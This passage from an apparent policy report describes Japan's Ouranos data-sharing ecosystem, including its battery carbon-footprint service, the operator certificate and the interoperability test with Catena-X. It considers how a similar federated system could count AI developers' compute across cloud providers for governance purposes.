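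An oversight network would be smaller than Catena-X, which has had to recruit hundreds of parts makers, many with little interest in data standards. At first, only clouds with thousands of advanced chips and the brokers that resell their capacity would need to join. But the network would need every large cloud, because a compute total that omits one is wrong, and the developer with the most to hide would choose that cloud. Catena-X can work well with some suppliers missing because each exchange is useful in itself.

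## Company data sharing in Japan's Ouranos Ecosystem

The Ouranos Ecosystem is a programme led by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to help companies share data between separately run systems. Its first large project is a network that already calculates the carbon footprint of an electric car's battery by adding up figures from many companies, while showing each company's figure only to its direct trading partners. The network's operator holds a government certificate, and in 2025 engineers announced that they had connected a copy of its system to Catena-X. That test is the closest available evidence on whether two sovereign federations can accept each other's checks.

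### Trade secrets and a European deadline

The idea arose because Japanese parts makers expected German carmakers to make them use Catena-X, and feared that details of their raw materials and orders would end up in data centres abroad. In October 2022 the IT company NTT Data and the parts maker Denso announced a study of a Japanese alternative that could still connect to European networks (JCN Newswire, 2022).

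According to METI's June 2024 overview, the ministry launched Ouranos at a G7 meeting in April 2023. A month later the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body, published draft guidelines for tracing batteries. NEDO, the state's research and development agency, paid NTT Data to build the system. In a trial that year, 64 companies exchanged data correctly, and the service went live on 7 May 2024, according to NTT Data's project report to NEDO (2025). The Automotive and Battery Traceability Center (ABtC), an association founded in February 2024, operates the service.

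The EU's battery regulation gave companies a reason to take part, since carmakers need supply-chain data to sell electric cars in Europe. But in an October 2025 presentation, ABtC (2025) listed the carbon footprint duty, originally due in February 2025, as having no fixed date. Duties to check suppliers for human rights and environmental risks had moved from August 2025 to August 2027.

### How the battery service adds up a total

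A carmaker asks its battery supplier for a carbon figure, and the request passes up the supply chain. Each company calculates its own emissions in an app, adds the figure it received from its suppliers and reports the sum to its customer. If a materials company reports 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide, a cell maker adds 25 and a battery maker adds 10, the carmaker receives a total of 75 but cannot see the materials company's 40. An outside body can check the figures, although in October 2025 ABtC was still waiting for the EU's detailed rules on these checks.

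ABtC runs the login system, the data exchange and the software that calculates totals. Other companies compete to sell the apps, which cannot connect without ABtC's certification. ABtC's presentation puts the number of app providers at nine in one place and five in another.

The battery platform's terms describe participants giving data to the operator, which passes it on, whereas Catena-X sends data directly between companies. The platform's arrangement is also more centralised than METI's general design for Ouranos. In METI's *The Ouranos Ecosystem Trust Study Group Report Summary* (2025), companies normally keep their own data stores, with shared services for small businesses that cannot run their own systems.

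A similar service could add up a developer's chip-hours without showing any cloud the others' figures. But the total would include only the clouds that the developer had asked to report. A missing cloud would be harder to notice than a carmaker's missing cell supplier, because a battery obviously contains cells, while a finished AI model has no parts that reveal which clouds it was trained on.

In another Ouranos project, an association collects electricity readings from Japan's network operators, rather than relying on customers, and supplies them to its members, according to METI's *Outstanding Initiatives to Promote Industrial Data Sharing Selected Under the Project Certification* (2025). About 80 million smart meters each produce a reading every 30 minutes, for a total of 3.8 billion readings a day. There are far fewer clouds with advanced chips than meters, and these clouds could report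 usage to a counting office in the same way, without relying on the developer.

### The operator's certificate

Gaia-X and Catena-X rely mainly on associations' rules and contracts. Japan also certifies "public-interest digital platform operators" under a 1970 law on information processing. The economy minister grants the certificate, and IPA examines the applications. ABtC applied on 30 July 2024 and became the first certified operator on 1 September.

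IPA's application guide (2024) requires an operator to follow IPA's guidelines, keep its system secure and check the security of other systems that connect to it. The operator must also publish the standards it uses, so that other networks can connect, and have enough money and staff to keep operating. Its terms must cover confidentiality and forbid the use of data for other purposes. A system under the influence of a foreign government does not qualify.

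The certificate lasts two years, so ABtC's was due for renewal by September 2026. The minister can demand reports from a certified operator and revoke the certificate if the operator no longer meets the requirements, reports falsely or obtained the certificate dishonestly. Revocation alone would not shut the system down. Operators choose whether to apply, so the certificate helps customers pick a trustworthy operator but gives the state no power over operators that don't apply.

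The main weakness for compute governance is that the certificate covers the operator and not its users. To be certified, an operator does not have to find out who ultimately owns a company that joins, so it could run a secure and reliable network and still admit a shell company.

### One use first, general rules later

Gaia-X wrote general trust rules and then looked for companies to use them, whereas METI had a working battery service before it set up a study group on trust in November 2024. The group met four times and examined eight uses of shared data, including in railways, electricity and smart buildings.

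In its March 2025 report, the study group found that impostors and unauthorised companies were a risk in all eight projects. It suggested that government records could help verify companies across industries. Risks from inaccurate data or an insecure platform varied more between projects, so the group left each one to deal with its own. The same division would suit compute. Clouds could share one method of verifying companies, while specialists worked out how to meter chips.

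According to the report, a car project could start without elaborate identity checks because the companies already had contracts to buy parts from one another and saw no need for new digital proof of identity. If the project grew to tens of thousands of companies, they would want a cheap way to verify those they didn't already know.

Some members of the group thought Japan had fallen behind on general rules. One noted that Europeans had already identified what different dataspaces had in common and standardised it. METI's summary of the comments also includes a warning that rules would not work without some compulsion, and that new laws or certificates would achieve little unless a named ministry was responsible for them. Another member wanted Japanese companies to have a system like Catena-X's, in which only companies checked against an official register receive credentials.

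In April 2025, a METI official's presentation described Europe's approach as government-led, with an overall design that favours European companies. That description fits the EU's battery regulation better than Gaia-X, whose rules are voluntary. In Japan, a ministry chose the first use, supported the technical work and certifies the operator under a statute. METI's project evaluation shows a request for 2.37 billion yen for 2025, the first year of a further three-year programme.

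| | Gaia-X | Catena-X | Ouranos battery service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | An association | An industry association, with German public money | METI and its agencies, with an association as operator |
| Order of work | General rules, then uses | Standards for one industry | One use, then a study of general rules |
| Approval of the operator | Gaia-X's own rules for clearing houses | The association's mandate | A certificate from the economy minister |
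| Path of the data | Depends on the dataspace | Directly between companies | Through the operator's platform |

### Ouranos in 2026

By July 2026 Ouranos had spread beyond batteries. In a Nikkei Business feature sponsored by NTT Data (2026), ABtC's head, Teruyoshi Fujiwara, said that a platform for data on car chips had started in April. About 500 companies were testing a system for tracking chemicals in products, and its organisers planned a full launch in October. Many of these companies had been emailing one another spreadsheets.

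How many companies use the battery service is harder to tell. When the service launched, NTT Data aimed for more than 500 within five years. In an October 2025 presentation, ABtC did not say how many had joined, but said that the cost made newcomers hesitate. NTT Data's sales forecast of up to 1,000 large companies and 5,000 small ones covers several manufacturing industries.

The chip platform is relevant to compute governance even though it covers chips for cars. It brings together data about these chips so that manufacturers can prepare for discontinued models and react quickly to disasters. JAMA and JAPIA (2026), the associations of Japan's carmakers and parts makers, opened a briefing in January 2026 by warning participants that collecting and sharing information could break competition law. Cloud providers that pooled data on their customers' orders would run a similar risk, even if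 they did it for safety.

### The connection with Catena-X

IPA and Catena-X agreed in April 2024 to test a connection between their networks. They planned to discuss how to authenticate users, transfer data and match data formats, among other subjects (Catena-X, 2024). The work began with a workshop in July, and the exchanges took place between December 2024 and January 2025.

The engineers tried two scenarios. In one, a European carmaker on Catena-X obtained a carbon figure from a Japanese parts supplier on the battery service. In the other, the data went from Europe to Japan. According to IPA and Catena-X's *Catena-X and Ouranos Ecosystem Successfully Demonstrate Data Space Interoperability* (2025), both worked, but on a copy of the Japanese system, not the live one.

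The two networks identify companies differently. A Catena-X member presents a credential from its digital wallet, while a company on the Japanese service logs in to an account that the operator has registered. The engineers connected the two with software that converted the authentication, the communication protocol and the data format, so each network could keep its own design.

This is closer to translation than to mutual recognition, because each network in effect had to trust the layer to represent the other's members correctly. In live use, somebody would have to be responsible for that. If Catena-X revoked a company's credential, for example, the layer would have to relay the revocation before the company made another request to Japan. The two sides would also have to agree who was liable if one of them admitted an impostor.

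The test did not settle these matters. NTT DATA (2025) said both sides recognised that they had to resolve several regulatory and operational issues before the networks could work together. Its report to NEDO also mentions institutional issues, without listing them. IPA's vice commissioner, Mikiharu Shimizu, described the achievement as technical and said the work had exposed operational and policy challenges.

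Fujitsu separately developed software that converts Japanese companies' digital identity credentials for use in European dataspaces, and tried it in a hypothetical case with Catena-X, according to Electronics Media's *Fujitsu Tech Enables Non-European Firms in EU Data Spaces*. Conversion can put a credential into a format that European computers accept, but if nobody has checked who owns the company, conversion cannot add that check.

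Some Japanese companies have taken the simpler route of connecting directly to Catena-X's live network. In October 2025, NRI, a Japanese research and IT company, began helping major parts suppliers do this with a connector that Catena-X had certified (NRI 2025). A supplier that connects this way meets the European network's conditions itself, so nobody has to recognise the Japanese network's checks. AI developers could likewise register separately with each federation, but that would make their total compute harder to calculate.

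A counting office would need a table matching such a developer's Japanese and European company numbers to recognise the developer as one customer. The Japanese battery service already does something similar when it converts between the company identifiers in its apps and those in its tracing software.

The carbon test was also easier than a test with AI customers would be. A carmaker usually knows its suppliers and can stop buying from one that misleads it. A cloud provider that accepts a customer from another federation may never have dealt with that customer, and could be giving it access to thousands of chips.

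### Whether the rules apply to computing

The regulation behind Japan's operator certificate defines the certified system as one that links data between systems run by different organisations. The certificate therefore does not cover an ordinary cloud, where a company only rents out chips. None of the four projects that METI's *Ouranos Ecosystem* listed in October 2025 concerned access to computing power.

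METI supports Japanese AI developers' use of computing power through GENIAC, a separate programme. Certifying a data-sharing operator does not determine who may use subsidised chips, so any identity checks or usage reports would have to be required by the subsidy's terms, the cloud provider's contract or another law.

The certificate would suit a counting office better than the clouds themselves. The regulation is meant for shared systems that would not be profitable for one company to run alone, and an office that adds up chip-hours fits that description. IPA would first have to write guidelines for such a system, and METI would need another way to make clouds report to it. An office run jointly with the European Commission might be the best way to count a developer's compute in both Japan and the EU, but the ban on foreign government influence might disqualify it from the Japanese certificate.
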